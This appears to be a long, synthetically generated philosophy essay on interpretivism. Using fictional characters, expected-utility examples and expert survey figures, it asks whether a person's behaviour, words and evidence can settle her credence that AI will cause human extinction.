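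Hypothetical choices can mislead an interpreter because what a person learns in the hypothetical situation may change the preference the interpreter wants to discover. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott imagines Karl cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming toward him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go around him than stop. An interpreter who doesn't know this asks what Karl would do if he couldn't change lanes. If Karl didn't know that he couldn't, he would try to change lanes anyway. If he found out, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't change lanes either, and stop. The interpreter would then wrongly conclude that Karl prefers stopping to carrying on.

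Elliott accepts that small restrictions on a person's options may do no harm. But to work out a full ranking of a hundred options, the interpreter has to imagine Karl with only two of them left, often two that he would never normally consider. Karl would have to rethink how the world works to believe he was in such a situation, so we could infer little from his choice about what he believes now.

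Changing Ruth's evidence avoids this mistake but reveals less. To find out how she ranks her second and third choices, the interpreter needs a case where she learns that her favorite is unavailable and learns nothing else. Real evidence comes as sights, sounds and news reports, from which she nearly always learns more than that. The interpreter also can't list Ruth's options without knowing some of her beliefs. Elliott discusses a fatalist, invented by Williams, who is always certain that there is only one thing she can do. Since she has only one option, whatever she does maximizes expected utility. Rationalization alone therefore can't show that Ruth isn't such a fatalist. To rule that out, the interpreter has to appeal to charity, because the belief would be unreasonable for someone with Ruth's experience of making decisions.

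### An offer to halve the risk

Suppose Ruth values avoiding catastrophe at ten years' income. If her credence in catastrophe is 5%, she should pay at most 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 years' income to halve the risk. If her credence is 30%, she should pay up to 1.5 years' income. An interpreter who knew how much she valued avoiding catastrophe could therefore tell the two credences apart by how much she would pay.

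But to face this choice, Ruth has to learn that the measure exists, that it works, and that a school librarian can buy it. She might conclude that the experts are asking the public for money because they are badly frightened. If she thinks such an offer is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, hearing it would raise her credence from 5% to about 14%, and she would pay up to two thirds of a year's income. Or she might be relieved that somebody has worked out how to control AI. If she thinks the offer is half as likely when a catastrophe is coming, her credence would fall to about 2.6%, and she would pay up to an eighth of a year's income. The interpreter can't correct for this without knowing how she would react to the news, which depends on more of her beliefs.

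A less dramatic offer, such as her employer letting her take part of her pension contributions as salary, would not change her beliefs about AI. But her choice would also depend on how impatient she is and what the money is for. The hypothetical choices that bear most directly on extinction are the most likely to change her mind about it.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers a related criticism, that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believes. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi may have thought it was avocado. Thoma accepts that economists must consider such beliefs when describing a person's options, but argues that preferences can still be patterns of choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes Thoma's two conditions for these descriptions. They should be consistent with the person's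 beliefs about the options, and they should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the person's choice.

A defender of revealed preference could use these conditions against Elliott. The interpreter would describe Ruth's option as buying a safeguard that experts turn out to be selling to the public, and her choice would reveal a preference about the option described that way. This may be all an economist needs to predict what people will buy, but an interpretivist wants to know Ruth's credence now, not the one she would have after hearing the offer. Thoma's economist also takes some of Ruth's beliefs as given when describing her options, and the interpretivist is still trying to work those out.

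Beck objects to the second condition. The obvious reason a feature affects someone's choice is that she cares about it, so an economist who follows Thoma has to rely on facts about motives that Thoma hoped to leave out. The objection matters for Ruth's pension. On Thoma's condition, the economist should describe the pension as "worthless if humanity dies out" only if that feature would affect Ruth's choice, which depends on how likely she thinks extinction is and how much she minds losing the money.

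Suppose the interpreter somehow knew what Ruth, with her present beliefs, would accept or refuse in every choice that someone could offer her. It would no longer matter that she has faced few choices that bear on extinction. If she would pay at most a quarter of a year's income to halve the risk, she can't both have a credence of 30% and value avoiding catastrophe at ten years' income. But she could have a credence of 30% and value avoiding it at a year and eight months' income, because 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.67 is about a quarter. Hypothetical choices depend on expected utility just as actual ones do, so the interpreter can still attribute a higher credence to her and lower the stakes to match. More offers wouldn't rule this out unless the interpreter also assumed, as Savage did, that a prize is worth the same to Ruth whether or not humanity survives.

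### What "ten percent" might express

The interpreter could instead ask Ruth to suppose that the safeguard exists and say what she would pay for it. She can suppose this without changing her mind about anything. But he would then have only her word for what she would pay, and he would have to decide how seriously to take it. He might as well ask her directly how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

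Suppose Ruth answers "ten percent." Lewis's interpreter at first treats this as another piece of behavior to rationalize, and a credence of 10% is one explanation among several. She may want to alarm a brother who never thinks about the subject, or to reassure a frightened pupil. Among her friends who follow AI, "ten percent" may be what sensible people say, because 1% sounds complacent and 50% sounds hysterical. Answering takes almost no effort, so a very weak desire is enough to explain it. If her credence is 1% and she would slightly enjoy her brother's surprise at a bigger number, saying "ten percent" maximizes her expected utility.

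The interpreter can distinguish between some of these explanations by considering what Ruth would say in other circumstances. If she is trying to alarm her brother, she would probably give a lower figure in an anonymous survey. If she is repeating what her friends say, her answer would change if she changed friends, but might not change after a serious accident involving AI. These are hypothetical choices of the kind Lewis used, and they are less troublesome than the offer of a safeguard, because a question from a stranger tells Ruth very little about AI. There are also far more of them, since Ruth could talk about the risk of extinction any day but may never have a chance to reduce it.

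She may also have no settled answer. If she would say 5% on Monday and 20% on Friday, with no new evidence, her answers narrow the range only to somewhere around those figures, even if she is sincere each time.

### Taking Ruth at her word

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. This excludes lies, since a liar doesn't hold true what she says. The interpreter can most easily separate what a speaker means from what she believes when both of them can see what she is talking about, as with "Es regnet."

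There is no such moment for a sentence about AI catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson* explains that a reasonable speaker has more room to disagree with the interpreter the further a sentence is from anything they can both observe. But Davidson also held that a sentence's meaning depends on what its words mean and how they combine. The interpreter can therefore learn what Ruth means by "one in ten" from what she says about raffles, dice and the weather. If she then holds true "There is a one in ten chance of AI catastrophe," he can infer that her credence is about 10%.

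This gives the interpreter a reason to reject some rescaled interpretations that no choice could rule out. On the Bolker-Jeffrey formula, a credence in catastrophe of 10% and one of 55% can fit all the same preferences if Ruth's utilities differ too. Both interpretations give her a credence of 10% that a certain ticket will win a raffle that doesn't matter to her. Suppose she sincerely says that a catastrophe is exactly as likely as that ticket's winning. If her credence in catastrophe is 10%, "likely" has its ordinary meaning. If it is 55%, either she is wrong about her own opinion or she uses "likely" in a strange way. The word would have to express her whole credence when she talks about the raffle, but less than a fifth of it when she talks about catastrophe, because catastrophe would be so bad.

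The strange meaning fits everything Ruth says, and Davidson allowed interpreters to reinterpret one sentence if they made complementary changes elsewhere. But the strange meaning is much more complicated, and it is hard to see how anyone could have taught it to her. This argument depends on a principle that connects words with beliefs. If the interpreter treats her remark only as an act, he gains nothing, because the formula preserves her preferences about what to say as well as her other preferences.

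Lewis's principle was that speakers follow a convention of truthfulness. Members of a community try to say only what they believe, they expect one another to do so, and each has a reason to do so as long as the others do. If Ruth's community says "ten percent" only when they have a credence of about 10%, and she is following the convention, then her credence is about 10%. Davidson thought communication didn't require shared conventions, as long as hearers could recognize what a speaker intended. He could therefore more easily accept that Ruth uses "ten percent" in her own way, perhaps to mean that the risk is worth worrying about.

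Lewis settled attitudes before meanings because, on his account, a convention consists partly of what people believe and want, so the interpreter can't appeal to one until he has ascribed some beliefs and desires. He also can't assume that Ruth is sincere, because that is a claim about how her words relate to her beliefs. But if he keeps strictly to Lewis's order, her words can't help him choose between credences. When 10% and 55% fit her behavior and evidence equally well, he keeps both and finds a meaning of "likely" to suit each. It seems better to judge complete interpretations, including meanings, and to reject the one that needs a strange meaning of "likely". This would fit Elliott's view that Lewis's theory settles a person's beliefs, desires and experiences together, with none of them coming first.

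### Helen's 20%

Ruth's neighbor Helen tells everyone there is a 20% chance that AI will kill all of humanity before she retires in 20 years. She earns $4,000 a month after tax and saves half of it for a retirement she expects to last 20 years. She has chosen a seaside town to live in then, and she gives nothing to AI safety. The surveys from 1990 found that people who said they were more afraid of nuclear war saved less, but Helen saves as if AI posed no risk to her retirement.

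How much a credence of 20% should change her saving depends on what she wants. Suppose that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction, that she isn't impatient, and that her savings are worthless to her if humanity dies out. Suppose also that the catastrophe, if it comes, will come just as she retires. If *q* is her credence that she will live to spend her savings, the best amount to save each month is

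$4,000 × q / (1 + q)

The table compares this amount with the $2,000 she saves. The last column gives the cut in her spending, during both work and retirement, that would be as bad for her as saving the wrong amount.

| Credence in catastrophe | Best monthly saving | Cost of saving $2,000 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | none |
| 20% | $1,778 | 0.6% of her spending |
| 50% | $1,333 | 5.5% of her spending |
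| 95% | $190 | 39% of her spending |

An interpreter might say that Helen's credence is near zero, and that she insincerely says 20% because her friends work in AI and she doesn't want to seem naive. This explains her saving exactly. It also predicts that she would give a lower number to people who didn't know her friends, and that frightening news about AI would not make her reconsider her plans.

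Perhaps she is weak-willed instead. She may believe the 20% figure and think she ought to campaign for safer AI and enjoy more of her money now, but never get around to either. Lewis's theory allows for this, since it requires only near-enough rationality. But an interpreter who can always appeal to weakness of will can reconcile Helen's inaction with any credence, so he needs independent evidence of it, such as regret, broken resolutions, or relief when a friend offers to set up a monthly donation for her.

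On the remaining interpretation, Helen means what she says, but it makes little difference to the choices she faces. Saving as if there were no risk costs her the equivalent of 0.6% of her spending, so she has little reason to consult her pension adviser. Giving money to AI safety would reduce the risk by so little that she may reasonably choose not to. The interpreter therefore doesn't have to suppose that she is misleading her friends or failing to do what she thinks best.

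With no other evidence, this is the best of the three. Helen's saving fits a credence of 20% almost as well as a credence of zero, so it gives the interpreter very little reason to doubt her word. He would have much more reason to doubt her if she said 95%, because saving half her income would then be a very big mistake.

Her hypothetical choices could still count against her sincerity. Suppose she would pay at most 1% of a year's income for a measure she was sure would halve the risk, and that hearing the offer would not change her credence. If that credence is 20%, she values avoiding human extinction, her own death included, at a tenth of a year's income, or about five weeks' pay. Few people care so little about staying alive, so the interpreter should suspect that her credence is well below 20%.

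## Can a person's evidence settle what her behavior leaves open?

When several interpretations fit a person's behavior equally well, Lewis relied on charity to choose between them. In his later theory, as Elliott describes it, charity consists of "principles of humanity," which favor attitudes that are "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived." So if credences of 5% and 30% in AI catastrophe both fit everything Ruth would do, the correct one is whichever is more reasonable for a school librarian who has read a few articles on the subject.

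### How charity removes the bizarre interpretations

Lewis thought common sense limits what people can want for its own sake, and what they can find plausible before they have any evidence. A person might want almost anything as a means to something else, but "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible." These limits are presumptions that a person's behavior can overturn.

The limits on desire exclude the interpretation on which Ruth wants life insurance that pays out only when nobody is left to claim it. The limits on plausibility exclude the bubble interpretations, on which she is nearly certain that nothing exists beyond her surroundings. Suppose she starts life thinking an ordinary world a million times likelier than a copy of it that stops at the edge of her bubble. Both worlds would give her the same experiences, so nothing she sees changes that ratio. She could end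 up nearly certain of the bubble only if she started out that way. No evidence could correct that starting point, so Lewis needed a principle that excludes it directly.

Charity also counts against some interpretations that the Bolker-Jeffrey formula allows. In one, a traveler treats her choice of path as evidence about which world she is in. An interpreter can reject this interpretation if nothing in the traveler's life would lead a sensible person to connect the two.

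### Williams's version

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, gives reasonableness an even larger role. He defines the correct interpretation as the one that makes a person most rational, given her evidence and her dispositions to act. Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, illustrates this with Sally, an early human without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Two interpretations would explain her action: she believes it is a tomato and wants the tomato, or she believes it is a chunk of mud and wants to eat mud. The first makes her more rational, because what she sees gives her a reason to believe that a tomato is there.

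Williams favors an account of justification from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning part of the mind that aims at true beliefs and reliably produces them in normal circumstances, though it can still be false. Another critic, Imogen Dickie, imagines that Sally sees red balls turn upward because a demon is hitting them with a tennis racket on a whim. Williams replies that Sally is justified in believing that all red balls turn upward, since this is the best explanation of what she has seen, so an interpreter can ascribe this false belief to her. Similarly, what matters for Ruth's credence in AI catastrophe is the danger suggested by the articles she has read, even if they are wrong.

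Williams's view requires more rationality of people than Lewis's, which on Elliott's reading requires only that they be close enough to rational. If Ruth's evidence supported a credence of exactly 12%, Williams's interpreter would ascribe 12% to her unless her behavior counted against it, while Lewis's interpreter could ascribe any credence close to 12%.

### Pautz's objections

Pautz thinks Williams neglects consciousness. On Williams's theory, Sally's perception is about a round, red thing because her inner state has the biological function of responding to such things. Pautz argues that Sally has a reason to believe something round is there simply because it looks that way to her, and that an exact duplicate would have the same reason. Williams disagrees. If a duplicate came together by chance in an otherwise lifeless world, its inner states would have no functions, so he concludes that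 its experiences would give it no reason to believe anything.

Pautz also thinks Williams makes beliefs depend too much on a creature's internal workings. Williams had required a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz imagines an early human and a twin who has the same experiences and dispositions, but whose brain is a network that can't be divided into such states. He thinks the twin surely has beliefs too. Williams accepted this and revised his theory so that the form of an interpretation depends on how a creature's mind works. He still denies that a creature would have Sally's rich beliefs if it got its responses from an enormous lookup table.

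Pautz's remaining objection matters more for AI catastrophe. Because Sally has no language, he doubts that she could believe there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth, however she behaved. He suggests that experience and behavior give people simple beliefs, and that people can also believe something by being disposed to accept a sentence that means it. Williams replies that Sally could have such a belief without language. She might close a gate once eleven sheep had gone through, and with a vast memory she could do the same for millions.

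Whoever is right about Sally, Ruth could hardly have an opinion about AI catastrophe without having learned the words for it. If Pautz's proposal also works for degrees of belief, accepting "There is a one in ten chance of AI catastrophe" could be enough to give Ruth a credence of about 10%. The interpreter would then have less need to ask what her evidence supports.

### Is charity overkill?

Chalmers argues that Williams doesn't need charity to solve the bubble puzzle. Williams already assumes that perceptions have definite contents before interpretation begins. If Ruth can see that two posts are a meter apart, her thoughts about distance can get their content from what she sees. By adding up short distances, she can think about something 200 meters away, even if she can see no farther than 100 meters.

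Williams replies that this requires an account of how each part of a perception gets its content. Suppose some strange relation holds between the same objects as "one meter apart" inside Ruth's bubble, but between different objects outside it. Her perceptual system responds equally to both relations, so its function may not determine which one it represents. Appealing to evolution may not help, because the bubble could include all her ancestors' surroundings.

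Even if Chalmers is right, his solution would not determine Ruth's credence in extinction. It would show that she can think about humanity's distant future, but people who can do that may still give extinction very different probabilities.

Chalmers also doubts that responding sensibly to evidence is part of what it is to have beliefs. He says we can easily imagine someone who never learns from experience, but struggle to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. Williams's reply does not address this, but Lewis's theory suggests an answer. As Chalmers notes, a person who never learned from experience would behave in a recognizably odd way. On Lewis's theory, that behavior would be enough to override charity, which decides only between interpretations that fit the behavior equally well. It is much harder to imagine two people who would do the same things in all circumstances although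 only one of them learns from experience.

### What informed people think

Charity works well against absurd interpretations, but the rival interpretations of Ruth need not be absurd. Credences of 5% and 30% both fit her saving at ordinary levels of impatience. We can use charity to choose between them only if her evidence supports one better than the other, and people who know far more about AI than Ruth disagree by more than 25 percentage points.

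AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveys people who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% of recipients responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

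The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is close to AI catastrophe as defined here. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, with some as high as 100%. The 5% and 30% given by Ruth's two friends would not have been unusual answers.

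Smaller groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the survey's question for an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about the risk, and their version of the question mentioned AI development continuing "unimpeded". The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, also not a representative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. In a list that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compiled from secondary sources, estimates range from under 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, though not everyone was estimating the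 same outcome.

Panels that estimate more immediate outcomes also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years. But its examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

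### One reasonable credence or several

Researchers have read different things, some may have reasoned badly, and they may have understood the question differently, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the evidence supports several credences. Philosophers disagree about whether people who had the same evidence and made no mistakes could still have different credences. Defenders of uniqueness hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given proposition, while permissivists hold that it sometimes allows several.

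The disagreement is partly about which starting credences are reasonable. Suppose everything Ruth has read about AI is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That evidence would raise a starting credence from 1.3% to 5%, or from 9.7% to 30%. A permissivist can say that both starting credences are reasonable, because sensible people differ in how much weight they give to things like precedent or the simplicity of a theory. A defender of uniqueness has to say that at least one is unreasonable.

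On many questions, starting credences hardly matter once enough evidence has accumulated. Evidence a thousand times as likely given catastrophe as given no catastrophe would raise the same starting credences to 93% and 99%. But nobody has observed other civilizations building superhuman AI, and evidence strong enough to settle the question might not arrive until the catastrophe itself.

Defenders of uniqueness object that permissivism makes credences arbitrary. If 5% and 30% were both reasonable for Ruth, it seems she could toss a coin to decide how worried to be. A permissivist can answer that Ruth's starting credences and her evidence together determine one credence, so she would be unreasonable to move from 5% to 30% without learning anything new. This is a good answer for someone who already has starting credences, but the interpreter is still trying to work out what Ruth's are. If two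 sets are equally reasonable and fit her behavior equally well, charity gives him no reason to prefer either.

If uniqueness is true, charity could therefore give Ruth a definite credence even though she and her friends don't know what it is (unless the only reasonable response to her evidence is a range). Two people with the same evidence would also have the same credence, unless something in their behavior or brains distinguished them. If the evidence instead allows any credence from 2% to 40%, charity rules out credences outside that range but allows both friends' figures.

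Lewis seems to have been a permissivist. In a 1980 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that a "reasonable initial credence function" belongs to a person if, paired with suitable values, it fits her dispositions at least as well as any other such pair. He would not need to compare reasonable credence functions in this way if there were only one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also left room for other answers. In an interview reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate," and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

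### Using firmer credences as limits

An interpreter who can't fix Ruth's credence in catastrophe directly may be able to limit it through other credences. Suppose he has established that her credence in human-level AI by 2040 is 0.6. This is easier to establish than a credence in extinction, because she could expect to collect on a bet about it, and it affects ordinary decisions such as what her children should study. Suppose also that charity allows her anything from 0.02 to 0.5 for a catastrophe given that such AI arrives by then. Her credence in catastrophe by that route is the product of the two figures:

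- Lowest: 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012
- Highest: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Ruth's credence is therefore between 1.2% and 30%. Multiplying by 0.6 lowers both limits by the same proportion, so the upper limit falls from 50% but is still 25 times the lower one. The method is more useful for someone who thinks human-level AI is a long way off. If Ruth's credence in human-level AI were 0.1, the range would be 0.2% to 5%.

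The calculation leaves out catastrophes that could happen if human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2040, for example if it arrives later and causes one then. If charity allows her any credence from 0% to 20% in a catastrophe in that case, her total credence in AI catastrophe is between 1.2% and 38%.

Even Ruth's 0.6 may depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. If the wording affected Ruth as much, her credence in human-level AI by 2040 might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and her credence in catastrophe by that route between 0.4% and 30%.

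Breaking the problem into more steps helps only if she has firmer opinions about the steps. Suppose charity allows the interpreter to assign her any credence from 0.1 to 0.7 that human-level AI will turn against people, and any from 0.2 to 0.7 that people will then fail to stop it. The products run from 0.02 to 0.49, almost the range the interpreter began with.

Comparisons with better-understood risks may help more. On the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, a complete record of preferences could show that Ruth thinks AI twice as likely as a pandemic to wipe out humanity. If her credence in extinction by pandemic had to be between 0.5% and 3% to count as reasonable under the principle of charity, her credence in extinction by AI would be between 1% and 6%. That would exclude 30%, but the comparison helps only if there is less room for reasonable disagreement about pandemics than about AI.

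### Whose standard of reasonableness?

In 1974, Lewis judged Karl's beliefs by how his interpreters would have learned from the same evidence. But people who study AI disagree about what the evidence shows. If each interpreter applied their own standard, Ruth's credence would depend on who was interpreting her. A researcher who put the risk at 1% might ascribe a much lower credence to her than one who put it at 25%.

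Lewis's later theory avoids this by taking the standard from folk psychology, the common-sense theory of persons that everyone uses. But folk psychology offers little guidance on unusual cases. Lewis thought preparing for them all was "not worth the bother of solving countless problems in advance." Common sense probably implies that a librarian who has read a few articles shouldn't be 99.9% sure of AI catastrophe, but it is unlikely to imply that 5% is more sensible than 30%, or the reverse.

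Williams's standard requires methods that reliably lead to true beliefs in normal circumstances, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For credences, this presumably means methods whose 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time. But different methods give different answers about AI. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies will notice that none of them wiped out humanity, while someone who considers what humans have done to less intelligent species may be much more worried. Both methods work well on some ordinary questions, but neither has a track record on human extinction.

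Ruth could reasonably defer to the experts instead, but she would still have to decide how. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey would give her a credence of 10%, and the mean would give her about 18%. She would also struggle to find a neutral judge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models a question from the 2023 survey. Since such models learn from what people write, their answer of 10% may only repeat a common human estimate.

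### How someone can have an unreasonable credence

If interpreters always ascribed reasonable credences, nobody could have an unreasonable one. Suppose Ruth's colleague Owen has read the same articles and is 95% sure that AI will kill everyone within three years. He has stopped paying into his pension and borrowed heavily to travel. If convincing reassurance about AI would make him start saving again, his dispositions fit a credence of 95% much better than one of 5%. Lewis's theory gives priority to fit, so the interpreter should ascribe the unreasonable credence. The interpreter might try to defend the 5% figure by supposing that Owen doesn't mind being poor in old age, but that desire would be unreasonable, and it wouldn't explain why reassurance about AI would change Owen's plans.

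The harder case is an unreasonable credence that makes no difference to what someone does. Suppose Owen is instead 95% sure that AI will wipe out humanity in the 23rd century, but never mentions it and would act the same way if he thought the chance was 10%. An interpreter who considers only Owen's behavior and evidence has to ascribe the more reasonable 10%, which would mean that Owen could never have a secret, groundless conviction about the distant future.

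Lewis could avoid this result by appealing to the typical role of a brain state across a population. On his view, a totally paralyzed person can be in pain because she is in a state that typically makes other people wince and cry out. Similarly, Owen could be nearly sure of extinction if he is in a state that typically leads people to predict it confidently and campaign against it, even though it has no such effects in him.

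The appeal to other people requires a state that Owen shares with them. Lewis preferred to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single unit, because folk psychology doesn't explain how it divides into parts. "Maybe it divides into contentful snippets, maybe not," he wrote. Nobody else has exactly Owen's system, so the appeal works only if some smaller part of it, corresponding to his opinion about AI, also occurs in other people. Neuroscience might discover such a part, but common sense doesn't guarantee that there is one.

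If people do share such states, interpreting everyone together could also help to interpret Ruth. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Multiplying Ruth's odds of catastrophe by about eight raises her credence from 5% to 30%, and the interpreter can adjust her utilities to compensate. But if he has to treat everyone's states the same way, one researcher's credence of 25% becomes 73%, and another's credence of 80% becomes 97%. Charity may count against this interpretation because those figures are unreasonable for the researchers, even if 30% is reasonable for Ruth. Smaller changes are harder to exclude. Doubling the odds moves Ruth only from 5% to 9.5% and the first researcher from 25% to 40%, a credence that many of his colleagues would consider sensible.

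## When interpretations tie, is there no fact about the credence or a hidden one?

After considering Ruth's dispositions, words and evidence, an interpreter may still find that several interpretations tie, with credences in AI catastrophe ranging from 5% to 30%. An interpretivist will then say that no fact makes any one of these figures hers. Many philosophers would say instead that Ruth has a definite credence and that interpretivists are wrong about what it consists in.

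### Three steps to an indeterminate credence

In 2012 the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson gave a short argument for the interpretivist's answer:

1. A person's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that rationalize her behavioral dispositions as well as possible.
2. This set may contain several probability functions.
3. If it does, her credences are indeterminate.

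Hájek and Smithson assumed the first step, a version of interpretivism, for the sake of argument. Hájek had criticized such views in a 2007 paper with Lina Eriksson. In 2012, he and Smithson aimed to show that a perfectly rational person can have indeterminate credences. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem supports the second step for such a person, since preferences that satisfy all its axioms can fit a credence of 10% exactly as well as one of 55%.

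Exact ties are less likely among real people, because no interpretation fits their behavior perfectly. Ruth's neighbor Helen says there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, but a credence of zero fits her saving very slightly better. If only the best fit counts, a few dollars a month in pension contributions could determine her credence, and it is hard to believe that her opinion about human extinction depends on that. An interpretivist can instead count every interpretation that fits nearly as well as the best, which suits Lewis's requirement of near-enough rationality. The resulting range of credences has no exact endpoints, because nothing determines how close to the best fit an interpretation must be.

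The set contains pairs of credences and losses, so a list of the credences alone omits the loss that goes with each. Suppose one of Ruth's tied interpretations has a credence of 5% and a loss of 600 units if catastrophe happens, and another has 30% and a loss of 100. Her expected loss is 30 units on both. Someone who recorded only the ranges, 5% to 30% and 100 to 600 units, might combine 30% with 600. That would make her expected loss 180 and predict that she would pay six times as much for protection as she would. Averaging the credences and losses separately doesn't work either, because a credence of 17.5% and a loss of 350 give an expected loss of about 61.

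Ranges also leave out how a person's credences relate to each other. In the earlier example, on every interpretation Ruth thinks AI is twice as likely as a pandemic to wipe out humanity, but her ranges for the two overlap, which wrongly suggests that she might think the pandemic is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns that a range of values for a proposition is only a summary of the whole set of functions, which contains more information.

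### What is true on every tied interpretation

Lewis's cautious option was to ascribe to a person only what the tied interpretations agree on. Philosophers who study vagueness use a similar rule, known as supervaluationism. A claim is true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. With credences from 5% to 30% still tied, the rule gives these results:

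| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Ruth's credence in catastrophe is above 0 | True |
| Ruth thinks catastrophe less likely than not | True |
| Ruth's credence is below 10% | Indeterminate |
| Ruth's credence is 60% | False |

The claim that her credence is above 0 is the safest of the four. If Ruth would pay even a dollar to make catastrophe less likely, an interpretation on which she considers it impossible can't explain why. The rescalings that use her utilities only multiply her credence by a positive number, so they can't reduce it to 0. But this argument depends on what she would do, since her saving and her lack of interest in AI policy are compatible with a credence of 0.

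The rule also has the odd consequence that Ruth has an exact credence, because every tied interpretation gives her one, yet we cannot truly say of any number that it is her credence. Schwarz argues instead, in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, that any single probability function misrepresents important aspects of indeterminate beliefs, and that it is better to represent the person's belief state by the whole set of tied functions. On this description, Ruth does not have an exact credence.

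Comparisons between people are harder because they depend on whether the interpreter has to treat both people alike. Ruth's credence moves from 5% to 30% under a second interpretation that multiplies her odds of catastrophe by about eight. The same change moves Helen's from 20% to 67%. If the interpreter can choose an interpretation for each woman separately, he can combine Ruth's 30% with Helen's 20%, so it is indeterminate which of them is more confident. If he has to treat them alike, the possible combinations run from 5% with 20% to 30% with 67%, and Helen is more confident on every interpretation, even though the two ranges overlap.

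The interpreter has good reason to treat people alike. Suppose Ruth had a perfect duplicate, with the same brain, history and surroundings. If the interpreter could choose an interpretation for each separately, it would be indeterminate whether the two were equally confident of catastrophe, which is absurd. Lewis's later view avoids this result by interpreting a whole kind of creature at once. But if Ruth and Helen have very different inner states and dispositions, how their confidence compares may still be indeterminate.

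A related problem concerns one person at different times. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, considers arguments that no fact determines whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. He shows that these arguments can be extended to make it indeterminate whether words keep the same reference from one moment to the next. Williams thinks this result is unacceptable, because people could not rely on valid forms of argument if a name might change its reference between the premises and the conclusion.

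Interpretivists about credence would face a similar problem if they could switch between tied interpretations from day to day. It would be indeterminate whether Ruth had moved from 5% to 30% overnight, even if she had learned nothing and would behave exactly as before. Interpretivists can avoid this by allowing only interpretations of her whole life on which her credences change only when she gets new evidence.

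### Imprecise credences

Sometimes a person's credence covers a range because her evidence is poor, not because interpretations of her tie. Philosophers call a credence imprecise if representing it takes a set of probability functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce argues for such credences by comparing two coins. One is fair, and you have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know nothing about the bias of the other. You have no reason to favor heads or tails with either coin, but a credence of 50% for both would hide how much more you know about the first. Joyce would represent your credence in heads as exactly 50% for the fair coin and as the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other.

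In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Adam Elga gives a stranger example. Someone on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be more toothpaste? It is hard to see how any exact number could be right, and Elga describes the view that such evidence is too unspecific to justify one. He still rejects imprecise credences.

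Isaac Levi defended them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that refusing to settle on a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. Levi called the resulting belief states "indeterminate" and reserved "imprecise" for beliefs that we can't introspect or measure exactly. Anthony, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, also recommends "indeterminate" beliefs where the available information doesn't justify a definite estimate. But a belief can be indeterminate in this sense even if there is a fact about what it is. If Ruth concludes that her reading supports everything from 2% to 40% and nothing narrower, it may be a definite fact that her credence is that range.

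Behavior can sometimes distinguish an imprecise credence from a tie between exact ones. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be someone's credences in drawing each color. The first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. No exact credences satisfy both conditions.

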